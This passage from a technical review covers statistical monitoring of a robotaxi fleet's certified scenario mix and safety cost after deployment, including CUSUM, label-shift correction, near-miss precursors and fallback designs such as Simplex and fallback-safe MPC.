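The average factor is 1 + λ(Σ q_k c_k − d), which is at most 1 for every mix within the budget. With λ = 6.5, a clear-road trip multiplies the wealth by 0.987, rain by 1.013, road works by 1.24 and dark signals by 1.63. If dark signals rise to 2% of trips, the wealth takes about 2,800 trips to reach 1,000, five times as many as in the test for a change in the share of dark signals. This test takes longer because it must establish that the expected cost exceeds 0.003, not just that the share has changed from 0.5%. But it stays within its false-alarm limit if rain doubles. Neither test can detect within-class drift.

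### A change long after release

The likelihood-ratio test is slow to detect a change that follows a long period of normal driving. While the certified profile holds, ln L falls by about 0.008 per trip, so it is near −800 after 100,000 trips. If dark signals then rise to 2%, the test needs more than 60,000 further trips to raise an alarm, because ln L must first recover from that decline.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that limits the loss. It keeps a score W that cannot fall below zero:

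W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln(q_k(n)/p_k(n))).

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Normal trips keep W near zero, so a change after a million trips is as easy to detect as one in the first week.

The guarantee is weaker, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. The operator can control only the average number of trips before a false alarm, which is at least e^h. With h = ln 1,000, the guaranteed average is only 1,000 trips, which a fleet making 10,000 trips a day completes in under three hours. To guarantee an average of a year, or 3.65 million trips, h must be 15.1. Detecting a rise to 2% then takes about 1,200 trips instead of 540.

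The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the evidence from all possible starting points instead of keeping only the best. *E-detectors* (2022) extends both methods to e-processes in general, so an operator can also use them with Lindon and Malek's average over profiles or with the budget test. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that an operator can run several such detectors side by side, each aimed at a different change, and use the average of their scores as the alarm signal. Each detector's computing effort stays constant however long the fleet drives.

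### Errors in assigning the class

So far, every trip has been in the right class. In reality, software has to recognise from camera images that a traffic signal has no power. Suppose it flags 90% of dark-signal trips and, by mistake, 1% of the others. If the true share is q, the expected share of flagged trips is

r = 0.9q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.89q.

At the certified share of 0.5%, the software flags 1.445% of trips, and two thirds of those flags are wrong. If q rises to 2%, dark signals become four times as common, but the flagged share less than doubles, to 2.78%. A likelihood-ratio test on the flags needs about 1,400 trips to reach a ratio of 1,000, compared with 540 if the software made no errors. The test must use 1.445% as its baseline, because with a baseline of 0.5% it would soon raise an alarm even if nothing had changed.

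To recover the true share, solve the equation for q:

q = (r − 0.01) / 0.89.

The correction converts a flagged share of 2.78% to an estimated true share of 2%, and 1.445% to 0.5%. The corrected estimate is right on average, but wrong flags still add random error. At the certified share, the estimate's random error is nearly twice that of a perfect count.

This is the two-class case of a method that Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed for classifiers in general. Their example is a model that has learned to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it, and suddenly reports 5% in January. With several classes, let C_jk be the probability that the classifier reports class j when the true class is k. Then

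r_j = Σ C_jk q_k,

where the sum runs over the true classes. The developer measures the matrix C on labelled data, counts the reports r_j in operation and solves for the shares q_k.

The method requires that the classifier's mix of reported classes differs enough from one true class to another, that every class occurs in the labelled data, and that situations within a class look the same as before. The last condition, known as the label shift assumption, is the hardest to check. If low winter sun raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, the corrected share rises from 0.5% to 1.06% even though dark signals are no more common. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) likewise warns that solving the equations can amplify small errors in C.

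Lipton and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, the true shares have changed if and only if the shares of the classifier's reports have changed. An operator who only wants to detect a change can therefore test the reports directly, but needs the correction to calculate the expected cost.

Each trip can instead be split between classes according to how probable they are. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a framework for estimating how reliable a learned component is in each situation, divides successes and failures this way, so a situation with a probability of 80% receives 0.8 of a failure. This is risky for estimating shares, because the probabilities depend on how common each class was before. Under the certified profile, there is only a 31% probability that a flag means dark signals. If their true share rises to 2%, adding up such probabilities gives an estimate of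 only 0.9%, which would still look safe.

Repeating the calculation from each new estimate until the estimate stops changing gives the correct 2%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this maximum-likelihood approach with solving the equations. In the example, which has a single yes-or-no flag, both methods give the same answer.

### The window and the certificate

The length of the window determines which changes a monitor can detect. Suppose that on one day a year, a power cut raises the share of trips that encounter dark signals to 30%. Averaged over the year, that share rises only from 0.5% to 0.58%, and the expected cost per trip rises from 0.0024 to 0.0025. On the day itself, the expected cost per trip is 0.0316, about ten times the budget. In a fleet making 10,000 trips that day, the expected number of hazardous events would be 316 instead of 24.

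For such a fleet, the table shows how the cost-weighted statistic T behaves with four windows. The third column gives the delay until T is expected to exceed the headroom after a lasting rise in dark signals to 2%. The last column gives the largest increase in T that the power cut would cause.

| Window | Standard error of T | Delay after a rise to 2% | Increase from the power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
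| 1,000 trips | 0.00027 | 400 trips | 0.029 |
| One day | 0.00008 | 4,000 trips | 0.029 |
| 30 days | 0.00002 | 12 days | 0.00097 |
| One year | below 0.00001 | 148 days | 0.00008 |

With a headroom of 0.0006, the power cut is unmistakable in the daily figure, visible in the monthly one and invisible in the annual one. The cumulative count in Haensel and colleagues' simulation of a growing fleet covers an even longer window, because it starts at the first trip. An operator can run several windows at once, but each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same. CUSUM doesn't need a fixed window, because its score covers only the data since it was last zero.

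No statistical method can decide whether the day of the power cut violates the certificate, because that depends on the period the budget applies to. The fleet is well within the budget if it applies to the average over a year, but has exceeded it tenfold if it applies to every day. The certificate therefore has to state the period. It also has to state the fleet, because the same power cut may affect all of one city's cars but only a small fraction of the country's.

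Seasonal changes in scenario frequencies are more predictable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an automated vehicle that drives in the same city in winter and summer. It treats the two seasons as different operating domains because the same scenarios occur with different frequencies. In its numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer.

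They ask how much a winter without failures supports a claim about the summer. They assume the assessor is 90% confident that the summer is no more dangerous than the winter. Under this and their other assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 in summer. Even a move to easier conditions therefore preserves only part of the evidence. An assessor could hardly make the same assumption in autumn, when conditions get worse.

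A monitor with a single annual profile may raise an alarm every winter. Suppose the robotaxi fleet's heavy-rain share is 4% in the summer half of the year and 12% in the winter half, which averages to the certified 8%. The 120 rainy trips per thousand in the earlier table, which triggered the chi-square alarm, would then be normal for winter. The developer can avoid these alarms by certifying a separate profile for each season. The likelihood-ratio test remains valid if each trip's factor uses the shares for its date and the developer fixed those shares in advance.

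The headroom may also change with the season. If dark signals rise from 0.2% in summer to 0.8% in winter because storms damage power lines, the expected cost in winter is 0.00286. A certificate that covers each season separately would then have 0.00014 of headroom in winter, about a quarter of the annual figure. Much of the knowledge needed for seasonal profiles may be informal. Leest and colleagues report that companies' knowledge of seasonal patterns is scattered across chat threads, outdated documents and individual engineers' memories.

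### Classes too rare to count

A class can be so rare that most windows contain no example, but its share must then grow many times over to use up the headroom, which makes the change easier to detect. Suppose one trip in 100,000 meets a flooded street, and such a trip has an expected cost of 0.5. The share would have to increase about 120-fold, to 0.12%, before the fleet exceeded its budget. In a likelihood-ratio test designed to detect that share, each flooded street multiplies L by about 120, so two within 2,000 trips are enough to push L past an alarm threshold of 1,000.

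The certified share is the weak point, because even a million trips would contain only about ten examples from which to estimate it. If the true share had been one in 5,000 all along, two flooded streets within 2,000 trips would happen fairly often by chance.

Herd and colleagues estimate the share of each combination of conditions by multiplying the shares of the individual conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. This makes better use of scarce data, but it assumes that the conditions are independent. If 1% of trips are in fog and 10% are at dawn or dusk, multiplication gives 0.1% for both. But if half of the foggy trips are at dawn or dusk, the true share is 0.5%.

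A controller can perform worst in such combinations. When Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on street images, it found 65% of the people overall but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

For the frequency monitor, the developer can merge rare classes that have similar costs. A shift from one to another would hardly change the expected cost, and the merged class is easier to count. But merging a rare, costly class with a common, harmless one would hide a shift toward the costly class.

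### Events that affect many vehicles at once

The delays and false-alarm rates above assume that each trip's class is independent of the others. A power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025 breaks this assumption by sending many cars through dark signals within hours. Perhaps 30% of trips during a cut will pass through dark signals, which raises the average factor in the likelihood-ratio test from 1 to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.985 = 1.9. The gambler's wealth then nearly doubles with each trip on average, and the 0.1% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

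Such clusters may be part of the certified profile. Suppose dark signals occur only in local power cuts, each affecting 50 trips. With 10,000 trips a day, the certified share of 0.5% means an average of one power cut a day. If the cuts occur independently, 37% of days have none, and 8% have three or more. On those days with three or more, at least 1.5% of trips pass through dark signals, and the expected cost for the day is over budget although the profile has not changed. A monitor that treats the trips as independent would repeatedly raise false alarms.

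The operator can count power cuts instead of trips. If power cuts rise from an average of one a day to four, the likelihood ratio computed from the daily counts takes about 2.7 days, or 27,000 trips, to reach 1,000. That is 50 times the 540 trips calculated for independent trips, because 50 trips in the same power cut give about as much evidence as one. Power cuts can also cluster, for example when one storm causes several. It is then better to count storms, but detection takes even longer.

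During a power cut, the operator needs to know immediately that many cars are facing dark signals. A short monitoring window can show this, but concluding that the long-term profile has changed requires more events.

Varying demand is less of a problem. Lindon and Malek show that when the rates of several kinds of event change by the same factor, the probability that the next event is of a given kind stays the same. A busy Saturday with twice as many trips in every class therefore does not affect a test of each class's share of trips, but a rush hour that adds trips mainly at road works does.

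### Evidence from real data

More general monitors can work without predefined scenario classes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal test martingales. For each new data point, these calculate the share of points so far that are at least as strange, measured for example by how far the model's prediction was from the true value. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against this even spread, and its accumulated wealth obeys Ville's inequality.

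The weighted version also estimates how the mix of inputs has shifted and reweights the earlier points to match, which avoids alarms about harmless changes. In one test with medical expenditure data, the mix changed after 500 of 3,000 points without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. Only the unweighted monitor raised an alarm. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed instead, the weighted monitor needed 116 points on average to detect the change, compared with 537 for a method that tracked the model's errors directly with the same limit on false alarms.

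This adaptation can hide a breach of a cost budget. If dark signals became four times as common but the model predicted equally well at each one, the weighted monitor could adjust to the new mix and raise no alarm while the fleet exceeded its budget. *WATCH* also runs an unweighted monitor that uses only the inputs and responds to changes in the mix. This monitor is closer to a frequency monitor, although it does not weight the changes by cost.

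Its guarantees also do not cover events that come in clusters. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after finding a counterexample, and it now requires that each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. A power cut violates this condition, because the next trip is much more likely to meet dark signals if the most recent trips did. The correction does not affect their experiments, which used datasets rather than a deployed controller.

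No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a monitor of scenario frequencies on a deployed learned controller. Herd and colleagues used a simulation and a collection of street images. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which links drift monitoring to a choice of countermeasures, reports results on image datasets and an artificial data stream. Live tests of monitors for learned systems are rare in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 describe offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

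Sequential tests on counts have worked in ordinary software. Lindon and Malek describe a streaming company that gave some users a new version of its program and counted successful video starts among users with and without it. The test took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The company had far more events than a robotaxi fleet has trips, and it could compare two groups of users at the same time, whereas a fleet operator usually has only the certified profile for comparison.

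## Can the safety cost itself be monitored instead?

A cost monitor tests whether the observed safety cost per episode still fits the certified level. In the robotaxi example, it needs one number per trip, 1 for a hazardous event and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to define scenario classes, estimate their shares or recognise an unpowered signal in a camera image. The monitor can also detect drift within a class and harm from situations outside the certified classes, and harmless shifts do not affect it. However, hazardous events are rare, and the monitor can count them only after they happen.

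### Counting harm instead of dark signals

Suppose, as before, that dark signals rise from 0.5% to 2% of trips, replacing only clear-road trips. The expected cost rises from 0.0024 to about 0.0039. A likelihood-ratio test on hazardous events multiplies its evidence by 1.62 for each trip with such an event and by 0.9985 for every other trip. The evidence takes about 17,800 trips on average to reach 1,000, the threshold for a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. Counting dark signals directly takes 540 trips, about 33 times fewer.

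The gap is so large because dark signals become four times as common, while hazardous events become only 1.6 times as common. Most hazardous events come from the other classes, and nine out of ten dark-signal trips end without one.

The table compares the two tests for several changes, with each test designed to detect the exact change that occurs. The last column shows how many more hazardous events occur than the certified rate allows before the cost test raises an alarm.

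| Change | New expected cost | Trips, counting dark signals | Trips, counting hazardous events | Additional hazardous events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark signals rise to 1.2% | 0.0031 | 2,000 | 75,000 | 52 |
| Dark signals rise to 2% | 0.0039 | 540 | 17,800 | 26 |
| Dark signals rise to 30% | 0.0316 | 7 | 130 | 4 |
| Dark-signal trips become three times as dangerous | 0.0034 | no detection | 37,000 | 37 |

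Small increases in the safety cost take the longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for a general method, whose expected detection delay depends inversely on the rise in expected loss.

These figures assume that software recognises every dark signal correctly and that the engineers know the size of the change in advance. With the imperfect recognition software from the earlier example, the frequency test needs 1,400 trips, so its advantage falls from 33-fold to 13-fold. The frequency test also has to count the right class, whereas a cost test responds to a given rise in hazardous events whatever the cause.

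Showing that the cost has changed from its certified level is also easier than showing that it exceeds the budget. The cost test needs about 58,000 trips to reject an expected cost of 0.003 when the true value is 0.0039, which is almost six days for a fleet making 10,000 trips a day. The budget test on scenario shares needed 2,800 trips.

Costs that can take values other than 0 and 1 are even harder to monitor. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) points out that bounding an average cost takes more episodes than bounding the probability of exceeding a limit. With 100 episodes, one common 95% upper bound on the average is almost 9% of the largest possible cost, even if every observed cost was zero.

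### Using the rewards within an episode

Rewards recorded at every step provide far more data than one number per trip. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, use these rewards to detect when a fixed controller starts to perform worse. Rewards within an episode depend on one another, and some steps are much noisier than others. Their test therefore weights the steps by 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a column of ones and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards at different steps.

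If the steps are independent, this means dividing each reward by its variance. Suppose an episode has two steps with variances of 1 and 100, and both rewards fall by 1. The plain sum falls by 2 and has a standard deviation of about 10, so the change is hard to distinguish from noise. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005. Detecting the deterioration with the weighted sum therefore takes about 25 times fewer episodes.

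Greenberg and Mannor set the alarm threshold by resampling whole recorded episodes, which preserves the dependence between steps. They limited the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run of 30 or 50 episodes. They tried the method on simulations of a pendulum being balanced, a running two-legged "cheetah" and a walking humanoid. When they raised the penalty on control effort, their tests detected the deterioration in every run, usually within a few episodes. In the pendulum task, a test on the plain average failed to detect it even when the penalty tripled.

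The weights can also make the test's results misleading. With a shortened pendulum, the average reward increased, but the test raised an alarm because rewards fell at the heavily weighted steps. Greenberg and Mannor value this as an early sign of change, but for a budget on the average it would be a false alarm. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the basic test failed. Running several tests in parallel, including one on the plain average, gave reasonable results in all the scenarios.

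Weighting steps doesn't help with a hazard count, because each trip has only a single 0-or-1 outcome. A fleet would also need a much stricter false-alarm limit. At 5% per 50 trips, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would have about ten false alarms daily.

### A violated performance bound

The closest match to a certified cost budget comes from robotics. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a controller together with an upper bound on its expected cost in the training conditions. They conclude that the conditions have changed in a way that matters for the task if the costs in new conditions violate the bound.

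Their robot arm learned to grasp mugs, with a cost of 1 for a failed grasp, and the bound was 0.1 at 99% confidence. If the average cost over n new attempts exceeds the bound by τ, the p-value is at most

exp(−2nτ²).

Three failures in three attempts, for example, give exp(−2 × 3 × 0.9²), or about 0.8%. With bowls in place of the mugs, the detector needed four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm.

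They also trained a drone to avoid obstacles using depth images. In one simulated test, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the expected cost. Two detectors that rely on the network's output scores flagged 98.6% and 100% of the test sets as unfamiliar, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%. In real flights, the cost-based detectors also raised an alarm when a fan produced a wind of about 5 m/s, which a depth image cannot show.

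Detection is this fast only when the cost rises sharply. Ten flights through narrower gaps between obstacles did not trigger an alarm. For the robotaxi fleet, with a bound of 0.003 and a true cost of 0.0039, the same formula would need about 4.4 million trips to reach a p-value of 0.1%. The formula does not use the low variance of rare events, so it is far slower than the likelihood-ratio test.

The detector can also give positive evidence that costs under the new conditions are no higher than in training, with "unknown" as a third result. However, it examines a fixed batch of trials, and the robot has to incur the costs first. As future work, Farid and colleagues propose using predicted costs to avoid some of those failures.

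### An alarm that allows for headroom

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that runs continuously and raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment exceeds the loss before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance. The threshold can also be a fixed limit, so an operator could use the cost budget directly and treat the headroom as the tolerance. The guarantee on false alarms holds even if conditions keep changing, provided the observations are independent and the loss has a known maximum.

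One experiment tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits on distorted ones. With a tolerance of ten percentage points in the error rate, only shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently caused an alarm, although this distortion would trouble a person least. Another experiment added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently did enough harm to cause an alarm. An OOD detector might well have flagged all of these images.

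Because the test uses the average cost since deployment, a long good record delays the alarm, as it does in the likelihood-ratio test. If the robotaxi fleet has made 100,000 trips at the certified cost before dark signals rise to 2%, the true average since release stays below the budget for another 68,000 trips. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every time point, but this weakens the false-alarm guarantee in the same way as CUSUM does.

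The test remains valid if the true losses arrive late, but it cannot raise an alarm before they do. In a fleet, analysts may need days to review a recording, and an injury claim may take weeks to arrive.

### Estimating harm without observing it

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the need for true outcomes by training a second model to predict from each input how wrong the main model will be. The monitor flags inputs with a high predicted error and raises an alarm when their share has grown too much. The predictions can be rough, because they only need to separate large errors from small ones.

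The false-alarm guarantee depends on harmless inputs being flagged no more often in use than during calibration. On four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, about 2% of its alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses disagreement between several predictive models as the warning sign.

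Without true outcomes, such a monitor cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. If drivers at dark signals became more reckless but the recorded inputs kept the same distribution, a fixed error predictor would flag the same share of trips as before. It therefore behaves more like a frequency monitor with learned costs than a cost monitor.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine predictions with a small number of true outcomes. In its simplest form, their estimate is

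average predicted loss + average of (true loss − predicted loss),

where the first average covers the unlabelled cases and the second covers the labelled ones. The second term corrects the bias of the predictions, so poor predictions slow the monitor down without undermining its false-alarm guarantee. In an image test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the true average loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, one using only the labelled images at about step 800, and one without labels not at all during the test.

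The gain is modest, and the experiment allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%. The correction would also be noisy if harm were rare. For example, if hazardous events occurred at the certified rate and analysts reviewed one robotaxi trip in 16, they would find an event about once in every 6,700 trips.

### Testing a certificate within one run

The monitor by Cao and colleagues tests a safety certificate during a single run. A barrier certificate is a nonnegative function B of the system's state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If B does not rise on average from any safe state, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's initial value. Engineers who learn B from data cannot be sure that this condition holds everywhere, so the monitor bets that it fails, betting more when B has recently been rising.

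The false-alarm guarantee applies to each run separately. At a level of 5%, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day could have up to 500 false alarms daily without violating it. An operator could keep the probability of any false alarm during the day at 5% by dividing the level by 10,000, which raises the evidence threshold from 20 to 200,000.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With valid certificates and a constant threshold, no starting state had an alarm rate above 0.9%, within the 5% limit. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about four fifths of the starting states.

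An alarm can occur when no harm is near. In one of the systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs with a more cautious setting still raised an alarm, although none became unsafe. Alarms can also come too late, as happened with a robot arm whose learned controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. When researchers introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, 83 of 180 runs left the permitted workspace. Stopping the arm at each alarm reduced this to 19. Some of those 19 left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise an alarm. The arm's monitor also used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which weakened the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, though no fault-free run raised one.

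The method needs the state on which B depends, but not a model of the system's motion. Cao and colleagues leave partly observed systems and brief excursions between measurements to future work. The monitor also can't detect scenario-mix drift. If more episodes begin in states where B is high, the average risk bound rises, even though B may still behave as certified in every run.

### Near misses as a substitute for harm

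Operators can get evidence sooner by counting events that often precede harm. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes two common measures. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed its movement. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other arriving there. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's vehicles. These models extrapolate from severe near misses to crashes.

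If near misses were five times as common as hazardous events in every robotaxi class, detecting the rise in dark signals to 2% would take about 3,500 trips instead of 17,800. This reduction depends on the ratio being the same in every class. Suppose the car does not notice dark signals and drives through without braking, so that hard braking is no more common there than on clear roads. The shift would then raise the expected cost by 62% without changing the hard-braking rate.

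Road data give some support for using hard braking as an indicator of crash risk. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) found that road segments in California and Virginia with more hard braking also tended to have more police-reported crashes, after adjusting for factors such as road class. But the link can be specific to one kind of crash. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight intersections with traffic signals, where hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. Such a measure may be of little use for estimating the risk to pedestrians.

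Raw counts are also misleading. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), a study of harsh driving events in Milan, cites earlier research in which street segment length and traffic volume were the strongest positive predictors of harsh braking. A fleet therefore needs a rate per trip or per kilometre.

Even a rate of near misses may not convert into a probability of harm. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the correlation with crashes varies with the context and the chosen threshold. The paper describes such measures as reliable for ranking severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. A cost budget limits absolute risk, so a precursor needs to be compared regularly with actual harm. After a hundred hazardous events, which would take about four days at the certified rate, the ratio of near misses to harm would be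 known only to within about 20%.

A precursor can also become less informative when engineers optimise for it. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) includes work that uses these measures as controller objectives or constraints. If training penalises every time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds, the controller may learn to stay just above that threshold, which would reduce the number of recorded events with little change in the danger.

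### Running both monitors

The monitors differ in which of the two kinds of drift they can detect:

| Monitor | Scenario-mix drift | Within-class drift |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency monitor | Yes, often quickly | No |
| Cost monitor | If the expected cost changes, often slowly | If the expected cost changes, often slowly |
| Harm predicted from inputs alone | If the predicted harm changes | Only if the inputs change too |
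| Barrier-certificate monitor | No | If B starts to rise on average during a run |
| Precursor monitor | If the precursor changes with the harm | If the precursor changes with the harm |

A frequency monitor and a cost monitor work well together. The frequency monitor reacts before much harm has occurred, but it relies on the certified class costs, which the cost monitor can show to be wrong. Running each monitor at half the false-alarm level keeps the total at 0.1% and lengthens each delay by only about 10%.

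The pair works even better if the operator records each trip's class along with its cost. In the table of delays, detecting a tripling of the danger at dark signals from the fleet's total took 37,000 trips. A test on dark-signal trips alone needs about 45 such trips, which the fleet accumulates over 9,000 trips of all classes. Running a separate test for each of the four classes requires a stricter threshold, which raises the delay to about 11,000 trips.

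Class records also help to judge a frequency alarm. Suppose dark signals have risen to 2% of trips, but the expected cost of a dark-signal trip is 0.05, not the certified 0.10. The fleet's expected cost is then 0.0029, still within the budget. A likelihood-ratio test between 0.05 and 0.10 needs about 410 dark-signal trips, or two days of driving at the 2% share.

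## What should happen when the certified profile no longer holds?

A car that comes to a flooded street has to respond within seconds, using only what is on board. When dark signals rise from 0.5% to 2% of the robotaxi fleet's trips, by contrast, no single car is outside its ODD, and stopping the one whose trip triggered the alarm would achieve nothing. The operator has to change where, when or how the whole fleet drives. It has more time to decide than the car does, but in a fleet making 10,000 trips a day, each day of delay adds about 15 hazardous events to the certified number.

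A cost alarm may not show what has changed, so the operator may have to restrict service before looking for the cause. Some events require both the cars and the operator to respond. During a power cut, each car has to get through or avoid the next junction while the operator decides whether to keep serving the district.

### Handing over or stopping

The oldest fallback is a person, either on board or at a remote desk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of certificate for AI agents that carry out financial tasks such as closing fraud alerts, with levels of autonomy adapted from automated driving. At one level, the agent asks a person to take over when it is uncertain. At the next, it enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards. People who supervise a competent system tend to disengage, respond slowly and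 readily approve whatever it proposes. Hsu and colleagues therefore think an agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a less autonomous one that relies on an unreliable person.

A vehicle's safe state is called the minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre that leads to it is a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some risk remains, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues point out that even stopping on an emergency lane can be dangerous, and suggest that an impaired vehicle should continue under tighter limits where it can. If the brakes have lost some of their force, the vehicle could lower its maximum speed or keep a larger distance from others. It would stop only if no suitable limits exist. The proposal is a short concept without test results, and the difficult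 part is finding safe limits while the car is moving.

The limits can also change during a manoeuvre. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car that is following another on a highway when it starts to rain. The gap was long enough for a dry road but is too short for a wet one, and the car needs time to drop back. The paper therefore sets one threshold for the braking capacity needed if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and another for the time until the gap is safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car can carry on or has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

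### Switching to a simpler controller

A vehicle can also keep moving under a different controller. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally drives. A decision module watches the system and passes control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. Nobody has to prove that the learned controller is safe, as long as the decision module and the backup are. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces this architecture to a 1998 paper.

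The backup can do less than the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade of capability for predictable behaviour. A robotaxi's backup might only be able to stay in its lane, slow down and pull over.

The switch to the backup controller has to happen while the backup can still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore has to check whether the backup could still prevent a crash, which is a stricter test than whether the current state is safe.

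A car travelling at speed v and braking at deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 m. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, the car travels another 10 m first, so the process must start at least 50 m from the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it must start at 77 m, so a switching point calculated for dry roads would be 27 m too late.

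The system in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) deals with this dependence by calculating at run time the region from which a backup can recover. It can also choose among several backups. The module needs a further margin because it checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which shrinks the recoverable region by the state's maximum rate of change times the time between checks. With ten checks a second, the car in the example moves 2 m between checks, so the dry-road limit becomes 52 m.

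Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft. Under the standard, crossing an inner limit, called the trigger threshold, activates a recovery function, while crossing an outer limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The space between the limits must leave enough time to notice the problem, select and start the recovery function, and complete the recovery. Designers must quantify these delays.

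ASTM also requires designers to work out where the arrangement protects the aircraft. An operating point is covered only if a monitor can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer has to develop it or disallow operation at that point. A situation that has recently become common should be checked in the same way, because a backup that works at an isolated dark junction may not work when the whole street is dark.

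US Air Force F-16s already apply this principle, with a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, saving the pilot. The main controller here was a person, but the switch works the same way for a neural network.

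### Keeping a way out open

Sometimes no backup can keep a vehicle safe from its current position. For example, a delivery drone that loses its vision above a busy road cannot safely land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by changing how the vehicle behaves before anything goes wrong.

Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Here the controller makes two plans each time. One continues the task using position estimates from a neural network. The other leads to a "recovery set", a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without that network, such as standing on the ground beside the road. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the vehicle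 has already taken the first step of a workable fallback and can carry out the rest.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. One controller slowed the drone on the near side until it found a plan for reaching the far side safely even if the drone's vision failed, and then crossed. Another controller looked for a fallback only after the vision had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road.

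Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to darkness, rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and 900 to test it. With a risk tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

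The guarantee behind these results has a familiar weakness. If a serious perception error occurs, the probability that the monitor misses it is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + D,

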